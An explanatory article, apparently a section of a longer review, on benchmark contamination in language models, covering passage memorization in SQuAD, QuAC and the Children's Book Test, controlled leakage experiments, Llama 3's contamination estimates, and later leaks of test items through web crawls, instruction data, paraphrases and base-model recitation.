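A reading-comprehension test includes the paragraph in the model's prompt, so remembering it gives the model no extra information. The hard part is working out what the question means and which words answer it, and an encyclopedia article doesn't explain either. In QuAC, the question usually also depends on the earlier conversation, which isn't in the article. Large models are ordinarily trained on Wikipedia, so most of the models being compared share whatever advantage it gives, and comparisons between them remain roughly fair.

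The opposing argument is that a test should predict how well a model will do on new material. People give models contracts, emails and yesterday's news that the models haven't trained on. If a model reads familiar passages better than unfamiliar ones, its SQuAD score will overstate how well it reads these documents, even if every competitor's score is equally inflated.

Familiarity could help in two ways. A model that has repeatedly predicted the words of a paragraph may have already learned who did what in it, which leaves less to work out during the test. The model may also be able to answer without the paragraph. It can answer "What causes precipitation to fall?" with "gravity" from general knowledge of physics, and the scoring rule gives that the same credit as an answer found in the text. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (Li, 2023) describes exposure to test inputs as a particular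 concern for zero-shot and few-shot results.

In 2019, language models could rarely answer factual questions from memory. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 questions from the Natural Questions benchmark without a passage to consult, and it answered 4.1% correctly. The smallest GPT-2 model answered no more than 1% correctly. Of the 1% of answers GPT-2 was most confident about, 63.1% were correct. Later models can recall far more facts, so they could answer more questions without using the passage.

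A model can learn from thousands of web pages that gravity makes rain fall, so removing SQuAD's article on precipitation from the corpus would not remove that fact. Passage overlap is therefore only one source of the knowledge that lets a model answer without reading the passage, and probably a minor one for well-known facts.

### Cloze questions and memorized books

The open-book argument does not work for the Children's Book Test, because the prompt leaves out the one word the book supplies. Palavalli and colleagues exempt from their rule any test that has no separate input and output, such as measuring how well a model predicts running text. A cloze question is close to such a test, because a model can answer it using the same kind of probability it learned to estimate in pre-training. In the item from L. M. Montgomery's story, a model that has memorized the sentence will give "Baxter"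 a higher probability than "Cropper", whether or not it has kept track of who warned the new teacher.

The 20 sentences before the gap may also help the model recall the book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, prompted models with between 25 and 800 tokens from a book and measured how likely they were to continue it word for word. Longer prompts produced more memorized text. Passages in the Children's Book Test average 445 words, so the long context that models were meant to be tested on using is also a long cue for recall.

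*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) presents a cloze test that almost nobody could pass from the passages alone. Each passage is 40 to 60 tokens long and contains one character's name, which is hidden, and no other named entity. In a typical item, somebody and his family go to the farm with seed yams and machetes, and the answer is Okonkwo, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. One of the researchers scored 0% without looking anything up, and always guessing "Mary", the most common name, scored 0.6%.

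"Speak, Memory: An Archaeology of Books Known to ChatGPT/GPT-4" tested two OpenAI models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, on 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Several children's classics were among the 20 or so books on which GPT-4 scored highest.

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (1865) | 98% | 82% |
| *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884) | 61% | 35% |
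| *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* (1876) | 58% | 35% |
| *Anne of Green Gables* (1908) | 54% | 10% |
| *The Secret Garden* (1911) | 49% | 24% |
| *Treasure Island* (1883) | 49% | 12% |
| All 91 novels from before 1923 | 24% | 7% |

Because the passages contain so few clues, nearly all of these correct answers must come from memory. The Children's Book Test passages, however, contain all ten candidates, and a careful reader can usually find the right one. A model's score on that test can therefore reflect both reading and memory, and one cannot tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

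Models also memorize some books much better than others. For works published before 1928, Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy correlated strongly with the number of web pages that quoted the book. Rank correlations, for which 1 would mean an identical order, ranged from 0.70 to 0.84 across two search engines and two training corpora. Ten-word phrases from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* had 2,590 Google results on average, compared with 279 for *Anne of Green Gables*. The researchers suspect that popularity explains both the number of copies and the accuracy, so the correlation does not prove that copies cause memorization. *OWL* (2025) also reports that models did well on *Alice in Wonderland* but had near-zero accuracy on less prominent books.

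Cooper and colleagues measured whole books rather than isolated names. They moved through each text in steps of ten characters, gave a model 50 tokens at each step, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

*p* = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

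They counted the 50 tokens as memorized if *p* was at least 0.1%. This requires an average probability of about 87% per token, because 0.87⁵⁰ is roughly 0.001. As a check, they ran the method on books published after the models' training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold.

They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training. Most models had memorized little of most books, but there were extreme exceptions. The table shows how much of two novels the models could reproduce in 50-token pieces with a probability of at least 1%.

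| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on Books3. Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* novel when prompted with only the opening words of the first chapter. But it had memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel, and Pythia had memorized almost none of either. A model that has trained on a book therefore may not be able to recite it.

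But a model can answer a cloze question with a much weaker memory of the text than it needs to recite it. Suppose a model gives "Baxter" a probability of 30% and "Cropper" 20%. It would probably get Montgomery's sentence right, even though 30% is far below the average probability per token needed to pass Cooper and colleagues' threshold over 50 consecutive tokens. A model could therefore score higher because of faint memories of a book that their method would count as not memorized.

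These findings support OpenAI's decision to drop the Children's Book Test for GPT-3, although we can't tell from them how far its score would have risen. GPT-2 scored 93.3% on common nouns and 89.1% on named entities, using books that had no significant overlap with its corpus. For a model that good, perfect memory of the test books could add at most 6.7 and 10.9 points. The main problem would have been interpreting a small increase, since strong models differ in the last few points.

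### Familiar passages in CoQA

The earliest direct comparison of passages a model had and had not seen in training comes from the GPT-2 audit, which used CoQA. Like QuAC, CoQA consists of conversations about documents, but its documents come from seven kinds of source, including news. GPT-2 scored 55 F1 on CoQA's development set without training on any of CoQA's examples.

About 15% of CoQA's news documents were in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 F1 points higher on those than on the other news documents. WebText could not have contained CoQA's questions, because CoQA came out after December 2017, the cutoff for links in WebText. This makes CoQA better evidence about the effect of passage overlap than SQuAD, whose questions had been online for years before GPT-3's training.

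If 15% of the documents give a 3-point advantage, the average score for news rises by 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 points. The development score averages five kinds of source, so news alone would raise it by only about 0.1. Radford and colleagues estimated a total gain of 0.5 to 1.0 points, so most of it must have come from overlap with the other sources. They do not break the figure down.

Reddit users had shared and voted for the news stories in WebText. These stories may involve more famous people or simpler events than the rest, which could make the questions about them easier even for a model that had not trained on them. The 3-point difference is therefore a plausible estimate of the effect of familiarity, but part of it may be due to the choice of stories.

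### How predictable SQuAD and QuAC passages are

Li tested whether models had memorized the benchmarks' passages by comparing the passages with old and new Wikipedia articles. The old articles dated from the period covered by each model's training data, which was 2016 to 2019 for GPT-3 and mid-2022 for three sizes of Meta's original LLaMA. The new ones were created in June and July 2023, after all four models had come out. Li shortened the articles to 107 words, the average length of the benchmarks' passages, and calculated each text's log perplexity, which is lower for text that a model predicts better. Li took it as a sign of memorization if the benchmark passages were about as predictable as the old articles and clearly more predictable than the new ones.

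All four models predicted the passages from SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) better than the new articles. The difference was smaller for the smallest LLaMA model, which has 7 billion parameters.

The new articles are not a fair match for the benchmarks, however. SQuAD and QuAC both favor articles that many others link to. An article that did not exist until June 2023 is likely to cover a recent event or an obscure subject, with names the model has seldom seen. A SQuAD paragraph about Beyoncé could therefore be more predictable to a model that has trained on thousands of other pages about her, even if it has never trained on that paragraph. Li's comparison cannot separate memory of the passage from familiarity with its subject.

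Li did not measure whether lower perplexity led to better answers. He used only the passages, because he had no suitable new questions for the comparison. A model may predict the next word of a paragraph easily and still choose the wrong answer span.

*Speak, Memory* offers some evidence on this last step. It tested whether models could give a novel's year of publication from a 250-word passage. GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it had memorized best and 14.5 years for the tenth it had memorized least. In a second task, GPT-4 estimated how much time passes within a passage. The correlation with human estimates was 0.50 for the best-memorized tenth and 0.27 for the least-memorized, but this difference was not statistically significant. It nearly disappeared when the comparison used fifths of the books instead of tenths (0.47 and 0.46).

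The passage usually doesn't state the book's year of publication, but a model that recognizes the book can recall it. To estimate how much time passes, the model has to use the passage. SQuAD and QuAC questions are more like the time estimates because their answers have to be in the passage, although many SQuAD answers are also well-known facts. On this evidence, recognizing a text helps much more with recalling facts about it than with understanding the passage.

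### Training models on the passages deliberately

A model may score higher on texts it has read than on unfamiliar ones because the familiar texts are easier. An experiment can avoid this problem by training otherwise identical models with and without the test material, then giving them the same questions.

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* describes an experiment on this question with SQuAD 1.1. The researchers trained small models with the same design as the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They trained one version on the ordinary corpus, another on the corpus plus the passages from SQuAD's development set, and a third on the corpus plus the passages, questions and answers. They trained each version three times with different random starting points.

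| Added to the corpus | SQuAD F1 | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.07 | 0.19 |
| Passages | 9.78 | 0.12 |
| Passages, questions and answers | 11.45 | 0.58 |

The passages alone raised the score by 0.71 points. The standard error of this difference is √((0.19² + 0.12²) / 3), or about 0.13, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gain, although three runs are too few to measure that variation well. Adding the questions and answers brought the total gain to 2.38 points, so the passages accounted for about 30% of it.

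This is the most direct evidence that passage overlap can raise a SQuAD score, but it is hard to apply to GPT-3. A model with an F1 of 9 can barely do the task, and its gains may come from learning to imitate Wikipedia's text. The researchers did not train a version on an equal amount of other Wikipedia text, so they could not tell whether the model benefited from these particular passages or from Wikipedia text in general.

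Palavalli and colleagues made the missing comparison, though they leaked complete items rather than passages alone. They started from GPT-2 Large, an already pre-trained model with about 770 million parameters, and divided each benchmark into three equal parts: one for fine-tuning, one for testing, and one of similar items that were not in the test. They continued the model's pre-training on either the test items or the similar ones, mixed with 10,000 samples of web text, and then fine-tuned it. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

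| Material added before fine-tuning | SQuAD 1.1 | Children's Book Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 19.4 |
| Similar items | 52.4 | 44.2 |
| The test items, with answers | 53.4 | 52.1 |

On SQuAD, almost all of the improvement came from training on similar material. Training on the test items themselves added only 0.9 points, which is within the normal variation between the three runs. On the Children's Book Test, training on the test items added 7.9 points, about eleven times the standard error.

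If training on the questions and answers gave so little extra benefit on SQuAD, training on the passages alone should have given less. This supports the view of GPT-3's developers, at least for a model of this size. It also suggests that some of the 0.71-point gain in the other experiment came from practice with encyclopedia text, which developers are free to give their models.

The Children's Book Test scores need more caution, because much of the rise from 19.4% to 52.1% must reflect learning to answer in the expected form. A GPT-2 model of the same size had scored 93.5% on common nouns and 88.0% on named entities when Radford and colleagues compared the probabilities of the ten candidates. When Palavalli and colleagues had the model write out its answer instead, it was right only 1.2% of the time without extra training. The 7.9-point difference between models trained on test items and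 models trained on similar items is more informative, because both groups were trained to answer in the same form.

Palavalli and colleagues also trained a model on SQuAD's test questions and answers without the passages. The score fell to 38.8%, below that of the model with no added material. They suggest that the training text looked too different from the test, which includes a passage. Small models apparently gain little from answers they were trained on in another format, so results from them are weak evidence of what a large model could do with a leaked list of answers.

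### Repetition and model size

GPT-3 trained on the average Wikipedia article more than three times, so the effect of repeated exposure is more relevant than that of a single exposure. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* also reports results for models trained on up to 20 copies of the test material. SQuAD scores rose at first but began to fall at around ten copies. In some tests, the model scored lower with 20 copies than with none. A small model that trains too often on the same few texts may learn less from everything else.

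GPT-3's three or four passes over Wikipedia are within the range where the small model was still improving. But the paper acknowledges that the number of passes after which scores start to fall probably depends on the sizes of the model and the corpus. It also reports that scores did not rise and then fall on every benchmark.

The researchers repeated part of the work with a larger model of 774 million parameters, adding 60 copies of test material with answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 22.9% to 23.9%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among the four choices, so the result is almost no evidence about whether larger models gain more. They did not include SQuAD in this part.

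Singh and colleagues studied a wider range of model sizes, from 1.4 to 65 billion parameters, and found that larger models gained more from contamination where there was still room to improve. This finding is a correlation, because they compared contaminated and clean items in finished models. Their 13 benchmarks did not include SQuAD or QuAC. The finding agrees with the results on books, where GPT-4 recalled far more names than ChatGPT and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 memorized more than the 8-billion-parameter version.

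Memorization also depends on factors other than model size. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce over three times as much of *Harry Potter* as Llama 1 65B, a model of nearly the same size. Differences in the amount of training or in the number of copies of the book in the training data could explain this. An estimate of how passage overlap affects one model's score may therefore be wrong for another model of the same size.

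Later training does not necessarily erase the effect. Palavalli and colleagues exposed their models to the test items and then fine-tuned them on separate examples, and the 7.9-point advantage on the Children's Book Test remained. But they acknowledge that the exposure came at the very end of pre-training, when its effect was probably stronger than if the items had been scattered through the whole corpus.

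### Llama 3's estimates for SQuAD and QuAC

Retraining the largest models for such experiments is too expensive, so their developers compare scores on contaminated and clean items instead. For each benchmark, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports the estimated performance gain, which is the overall score minus the score on clean items.

| Benchmark | Items counted as contaminated | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B |
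|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 99% | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At first sight, contamination raised the 70-billion-parameter model's QuAC score by 11 points and had no effect on SQuAD. Neither conclusion is safe.

The 0% for SQuAD means that no overlap threshold produced a significant gain, not that its passages were missing from the training data. Llama 3's developers pick the threshold with the largest significant gain, and they write that low thresholds flagged many SQuAD examples without showing any gain. This is modest evidence that overlap did not help on SQuAD, though the developers suggest that matches of eight tokens may instead be too short to pick out the examples that matter.

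Only 1% of the QuAC items were clean, so the score on them is imprecise. If the developers used the full development set of 7,353 questions, about 74 were clean, from roughly ten conversations. Treating the questions as independent gives that score a standard error of at most 50 / √74, or 5.8 points. If questions in the same conversation tended to get similar scores, the standard error could be as high as 50 / √10, or about 16 points. The developers left out benchmarks whose results were not significant, so QuAC passed their test, but they describe no adjustment for questions that share a conversation.

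Choosing the threshold with the largest gain also raises the estimate. The three models all answered the same few clean questions, so their results are not independent. If those questions happened to be hard, every model would appear to have benefited from contamination.

If memory caused the gain, the largest model should also usually show the largest effect, but the estimate for the 405-billion-parameter model is little more than half that for the 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-3 showed the opposite effect, doing better on its few clean QuAC questions than on the rest. Such a reversal between two audits is not surprising when the clean groups are so small. No controlled experiment has tested this on QuAC, so a gain of several points is possible but undemonstrated.

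BoolQ's gains of about four points are steadier. They seem to conflict with the Llama 2 developers' view that seeing BoolQ's passages without the questions was unlikely to give a model an unfair advantage. But only 4% of BoolQ's items were clean, so the clean ones may simply have been harder here too.

Comparisons of this kind can also miss a real effect. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* applies Llama 2's categories to the small model that had trained on SQuAD's answers. The model scored 10.2 on the "dirty" items and 9.9 on the "clean" ones, a negligible difference, even though training on the answers had raised its overall score by more than two points. Every item had been in the training data, so the "clean" items were contaminated too. A comparison can work only if the search for overlaps has correctly identified the clean items.

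Results are more consistent for a benchmark whose source text supplies the answer. In HellaSwag, a model reads a short description of an event and chooses the right ending, which comes from the original text. Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B scored 7.3 percentage points higher on items for which the web contained both the description and the ending. When they also counted items for which they had found only part of this material, the advantage was 6.2 points. The difference is small, and the contaminated items may have been easier, but the result is consistent with a leaked answer helping more than leaked background.

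### When memory contradicts the passage

Editing a passage so that it contradicts a familiar fact would help separate reading from recall. If the paragraph on precipitation were changed to say that rain falls because of magnetism, a model that relies on the passage should answer "magnetism", while one that relies on memory should answer "gravity". Every model would face the same question before and after the edit, so this design avoids comparing easy passages with hard ones. However, a model might reject the edited answer because it is absurd, even without having memorized the original paragraph. Swapping one plausible name or date for another would reduce this problem.

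*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a related test, in which the models scored substantially lower on Adversarial SQuAD and another deliberately difficult version of SQuAD than on ordinary SQuAD. The developers note that such a drop can point to overfitting on the original benchmark. The drop is weak evidence that the models memorized passages, however, because distracting sentences were already misleading SQuAD systems before large-scale pre-training became common, and those systems had never trained on the test articles.

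SQuAD 2.0 has a conflict between memory and reading built into it, because a remembered answer gets no credit on its unanswerable questions, such as the one about the plague bacterium. Suppose that familiarity with the articles raises a model's average score on answerable questions by *g* points and lowers it on unanswerable ones by *h*. With 5,928 answerable and 5,945 unanswerable questions in the development set, the overall change is:

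(5,928*g* − 5,945*h*) / 11,873 ≈ (*g* − *h*) / 2

GPT-3's similar scores on clean and dirty examples could hide opposite effects on answerable and unanswerable questions. A gain of four points on one half and a loss of four on the other would leave the total almost unchanged. The controlled experiments cannot rule this out because they used SQuAD 1.1, in which every question has an answer. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* used that version specifically to avoid bias from the many unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

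The experiments suggest that having read the passages raises SQuAD 1.1 scores slightly, and that most of this gain would come from reading any encyclopedia text. For SQuAD 2.0, it is uncertain whether having read them raises or lowers the score. Reporting scores separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, on familiar and unfamiliar passages, would take almost no extra work and would show whether a model was answering from the passage or from what it had already learned about the subject.

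## How questions and answers leaked later

In 2020, Brown and colleagues inspected overlaps between GPT-3's training data and SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC, and found the passages but not the questions and answers. Questions and answers can reach later models when web crawlers pick up copies of the dataset files, or when developers deliberately add a benchmark's training split to their data. They can also appear reworded, often in text written by another language model.

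Every split of the Children's Book Test can leak in these ways, as can the training and development splits of SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC. The hidden test sets of SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC should stay out of web crawls and training collections as long as the organizers keep the files private.

### Copies of dataset files

Sainz and colleagues point out that C4 contained the test splits of several benchmarks, which came from the code-sharing site GitHub. Individual items can also leak. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced some matches to online quizzes that reuse benchmark questions, and others to papers and blog posts that quote a question as an example.

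Xu and colleagues built a search index for 46 terabytes of web text and looked for 24 benchmarks in it. They took a 50-character string starting at each word of an item, and called the item dirty if at least 80% of its strings appeared in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a corpus of filtered web pages, 40.1% of 1,000 sampled SQuAD items were dirty, compared with 2.8% in the Pile, an older corpus.

The 40.1% figure measures passage overlap, because Xu and colleagues searched only for the passage in the case of reading-comprehension benchmarks. It is easy to misread because the paper's abstract gives it as an example of heavy contamination. They also report that 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline appeared with both the question and the correct answer, but that figure pools all the benchmarks, most of which have no passages. They describe their samples as test items, but SQuAD's test set is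 hidden, so they presumably used the development set.

The same project's website, *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, tracks new releases of Common Crawl. The table compares SQuAD with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For GSM8K, the project searches for the questions themselves.

| Corpus | SQuAD passages | GSM8K questions |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| DCLM-baseline | 40.1% | 0.4% |
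| Common Crawl 2025-05 | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Common Crawl 2025-08 | 33.0% | 0.8% |
| Common Crawl 2025-13 | 10.1% | 6.9% |
| Common Crawl 2025-18 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Common Crawl 2025-21 | 2.0% | 74.2% |
| Common Crawl 2025-26 | 8.5% | 7.3% |

Small edits can keep a Wikipedia passage from counting as dirty, which may be why the rates for SQuAD seem low. A 50-character string covers about nine words, and changing any of them breaks the match. If editors have changed more than about one word in 40 at random, fewer than 80% of a passage's strings will still match (0.975⁹ ≈ 0.80). Most of the dirty passages must therefore match text very close to the 2016 versions in SQuAD. DCLM-baseline draws on about a decade of crawls, so it could include the articles as they were then. A crawl from 2025 would have to include an old copy from another site, perhaps a Wikipedia mirror or the SQuAD file itself. The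 website doesn't explain the jump to 33.0%.

The jump in GSM8K is more worrying because the matches are with questions. One crawl contained 0.7% of the sampled questions and another contained 74.2%. A single site with a copy of the file could cause this. A developer who used the second crawl without filtering it would have collected most of the test.

### Training splits in instruction data

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on many tasks written as instructions with correct responses. This is called instruction tuning, and existing benchmarks are a convenient source of tasks for it. Sainz and colleagues name several public collections, including FLAN, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions. They think contamination is less common at this stage than in pre-training because researchers normally have to document their data. They do not say which collections contain SQuAD or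 QuAC.

In one documented case, the Common Pile's instruction data includes questions from both SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC. A model trained on that data has already been trained on both tasks before any fine-tuning. Its scores on the two benchmarks may still be useful for comparing it with fine-tuned systems, but they are not comparable with GPT-3's zero-shot scores.

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) use the title phrase for this kind of exposure, in which a model has trained on examples of a task but not necessarily on the test items. They tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to those of early 2023, on 16 classification tasks. Models were more likely to beat a simple baseline, which always gives the most common answer, on tasks published before their training data was collected. They also examined 51 pairings of a model with a task published after its training data was collected, where the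 model could not produce examples of the task. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairings.

One of the tasks was QNLI, whose questions come from SQuAD. Li and Flanigan searched the fine-tuning data of Vicuna and Alpaca, two models built on Meta's LLaMA. They found 28 QNLI examples in Vicuna's data and none in Alpaca's. Vicuna scored 10.0% higher than LLaMA on QNLI, while Alpaca scored 0.4% lower.

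This comparison is suggestive, but instruction tuning can raise scores for other reasons. Vicuna also improved by 10.3% on StrategyQA, and Alpaca by 24.2% on CREPE, even though Li and Flanigan found no examples of either task in those models' data. They may also have missed some examples, because they searched for particular wordings. They acknowledge that finding examples proves exposure, but that not finding any does little to rule it out.

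### Asking ChatGPT to recite the datasets

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so outsiders had to look for leaked benchmark data in its output. In a June 2023 blog post, *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked ChatGPT to generate the first items of a particular split of a named dataset in a specified file format. They called a split contaminated if ChatGPT produced real items with their labels, and suspicious if it produced only characteristic details such as the format or the style of the item numbers.

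ChatGPT produced accurate examples from SQuAD 2.0, which is evidence that the questions and answers had leaked, not just the passages. The researchers also tested QuAC, but they single out SQuAD 2.0 and MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, when describing the results. Their summary does not list the Children's Book Test among the datasets.

The most detailed example comes from CoNLL-03, a dataset for finding names in news text. ChatGPT reproduced its first training item perfectly and could also generate items from the development and test splits. It repeated annotation errors too, such as a label that marks China as a person. A model that had only learned the task well would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place.

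A model that can recite the first items in a file might be able to recite almost none of the rest, since tutorials and dataset previews probably show the first items most often. *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* does not estimate what share of SQuAD 2.0 ChatGPT could reproduce, so readers cannot use it to work out how much contamination had raised ChatGPT's score.

Outsiders also can't use the method on a hidden test set, because they have no questions to compare with the output. The researchers marked such splits as not available. Only the organizers of SQuAD and QuAC could run this check on their hidden questions, so a lack of reported leaks is weak evidence that none has happened.

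Hidden tests can also leak through closed models, because researchers who test a model through a company's online service send the company the benchmark questions. In their later paper on contamination, Sainz and colleagues warn that companies have a strong incentive to examine what users type and retrain their models where performance is poor. SQuAD's original arrangement avoided this risk because researchers submitted their systems to the organizers. A model that runs only on its owner's computers can't be submitted, so the organizers would have to send out the hidden questions to score it.

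### The CONDA database

Sainz and colleagues also called for a public registry of contamination cases. They started one on GitHub, *lm contamination*, and warned that it was incomplete. In 2024 a workshop on data contamination, CONDA, organized a larger shared effort to collect evidence. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists the following models for the three benchmarks:

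| Benchmark | Models with a contamination report |
|---|---|
| Children's Book Test | None |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, FLAN, GLaM, PaLM |
| QuAC | GPT-3, GLaM |

Some models in this table may have trained only on the passages, not the questions. Brown and colleagues found only passages in GPT-3's training data. The entry for FLAN, a Google model trained on the instruction collection of the same name, is based on shared 13-grams, which usually come from passages. It does not show that FLAN's developers used SQuAD 2.0 for instruction tuning. GPT-3.5's training data is secret, so the evidence for its entry has to come from the model's behavior.

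The empty row for the Children's Book Test is also misleading. OpenAI had reported four years earlier that GPT-3's training data contained almost the whole benchmark, one of the clearest cases of contamination on record. The database relies on contributors, who cover the benchmarks they care about, and by 2024 few people were still testing models on this one.

### Items that return in other words

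Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. Benchmark questions and answers can leak this way even if no one handles the original file. Alpaca was trained on the output of a GPT-3 model, and Vicuna on conversations with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT can reproduce questions from SQuAD 2.0, it can also reword them, and searches for shared wording often miss the reworded versions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training examples with much the same meaning as a test item but different wording. They call the resulting problem soft contamination. Duplicates can appear without a leak, since two people can easily invent the same exercise. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, is to write a function that flattens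 a nested list, and Olmo 3's data contained a different program that does the same thing.

The researchers used a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They embedded all of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data they studied and 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They then took the 100 training texts most similar to each test item and had another model judge whether any was a true duplicate. They checked 190 of these judgments by hand and found them generally reliable.

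Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. The CodeForces figure fell to 28.4% when the researchers checked only the single most similar text for each item, so the result depends heavily on how many texts are checked. The data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also contained word-for-word copies of 70% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data for contamination and reported results on ZebraLogic.

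Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or reworded versions of half a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the half used for training and 2 points on the other half. Reworded versions raised it by 9 and 7 points, respectively. On MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, both kinds raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. But reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised accuracy, and one heavily altered version made the model worse.

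Some of this may not count as contamination. A programmer who has flattened many lists has learned a real skill, and MBPP is supposed to measure such skills. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the gains are "shallow" because they mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, although training on reworded MBPP tasks also raised scores on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. The gains on untouched items resemble Palavalli and colleagues' results for SQuAD, where training on similar items helped almost as much as training on the test items.

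Spiesberger and colleagues did not search for duplicates of SQuAD or QuAC questions. Duplicates of SQuAD questions are plausible, because Olmo 3's developers had a model write new questions about Wikipedia passages. A short paragraph on precipitation supports only a few obvious questions, such as what makes precipitation fall, so a model could write the same question and answer as a crowdworker without having trained on SQuAD. QuAC's questions are less likely to be duplicated this way, because most depend on a particular conversation.

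In July 2026, a disclosure about the language model Soofi S reported that rephrased questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, had entered its training data. The curves tracking the model's scores during training showed nothing unusual. Scores normally rise during training, so leaked questions spread through the data could add to the rise without causing a visible jump.

### Complete test items in base models

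*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), by researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR, gives more direct evidence of leaks in pre-training. It tests four base models (models released without instruction tuning) from DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu.

If a prompt contains several solved questions and one unsolved question, a base model will often answer the unsolved one and then generate more questions in the same format. The method relies on this extra output, which evaluation software normally cuts off. The researchers let the model continue and compared the extra questions with the benchmark's other test items, leaving out any that were already in the prompt.

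An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, the reference answer, and either all the answer options or the passage in a single generated item. Capitalization and spacing could differ, but paraphrases and equivalent answers did not count. The table shows the share of items each model reproduced under this rule.

| Benchmark | Items | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
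|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,536 | 3.3% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| TriviaQA | 17,944 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base is the most extreme case. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it wrote out the test questions that followed in their published order. Of the next 15 it generated, 14 matched completely. On HumanEval, it reproduced the benchmark's own solutions and a typo, "examble". This is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the test file or a copy of it.

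The matches on WinoGrande are much weaker evidence of a leak. Its items come in pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. The paper therefore advises against treating these matches as leaks.

The DROP results may need similar caution. DROP is the only one of these benchmarks with Wikipedia passages to read, and it has about 16 questions per passage. Because the prompt already contains the tested question's passage, a model could copy it and add a predictable question, such as one about the longest field goal, that happens to be in the benchmark. The four models also have similar rates on DROP, as they do on WinoGrande, and ERNIE has the lowest rate despite its leaks elsewhere. The 1.9% to 3.3% may therefore include many items that the models never trained on. The number of DROP items matches the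 development set used for GPT-3, so these results cover public questions, not DROP's private test set.

The strict rule can also miss many leaked items. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's questions but has its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% counted as leaked once the solution had to match too. For DROP, the output stopped after 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, so an item with a longer passage could never match. A model may also have learned an answer without being able to write out the question unprompted. The paper acknowledges that finding no matches does not prove the training data was clean.

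To estimate how much the scores depend on leaks, the researchers recalculated them with every leaked item marked wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers to items not counted as leaked / all items

| Average over 20 benchmarks | Original score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
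| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |

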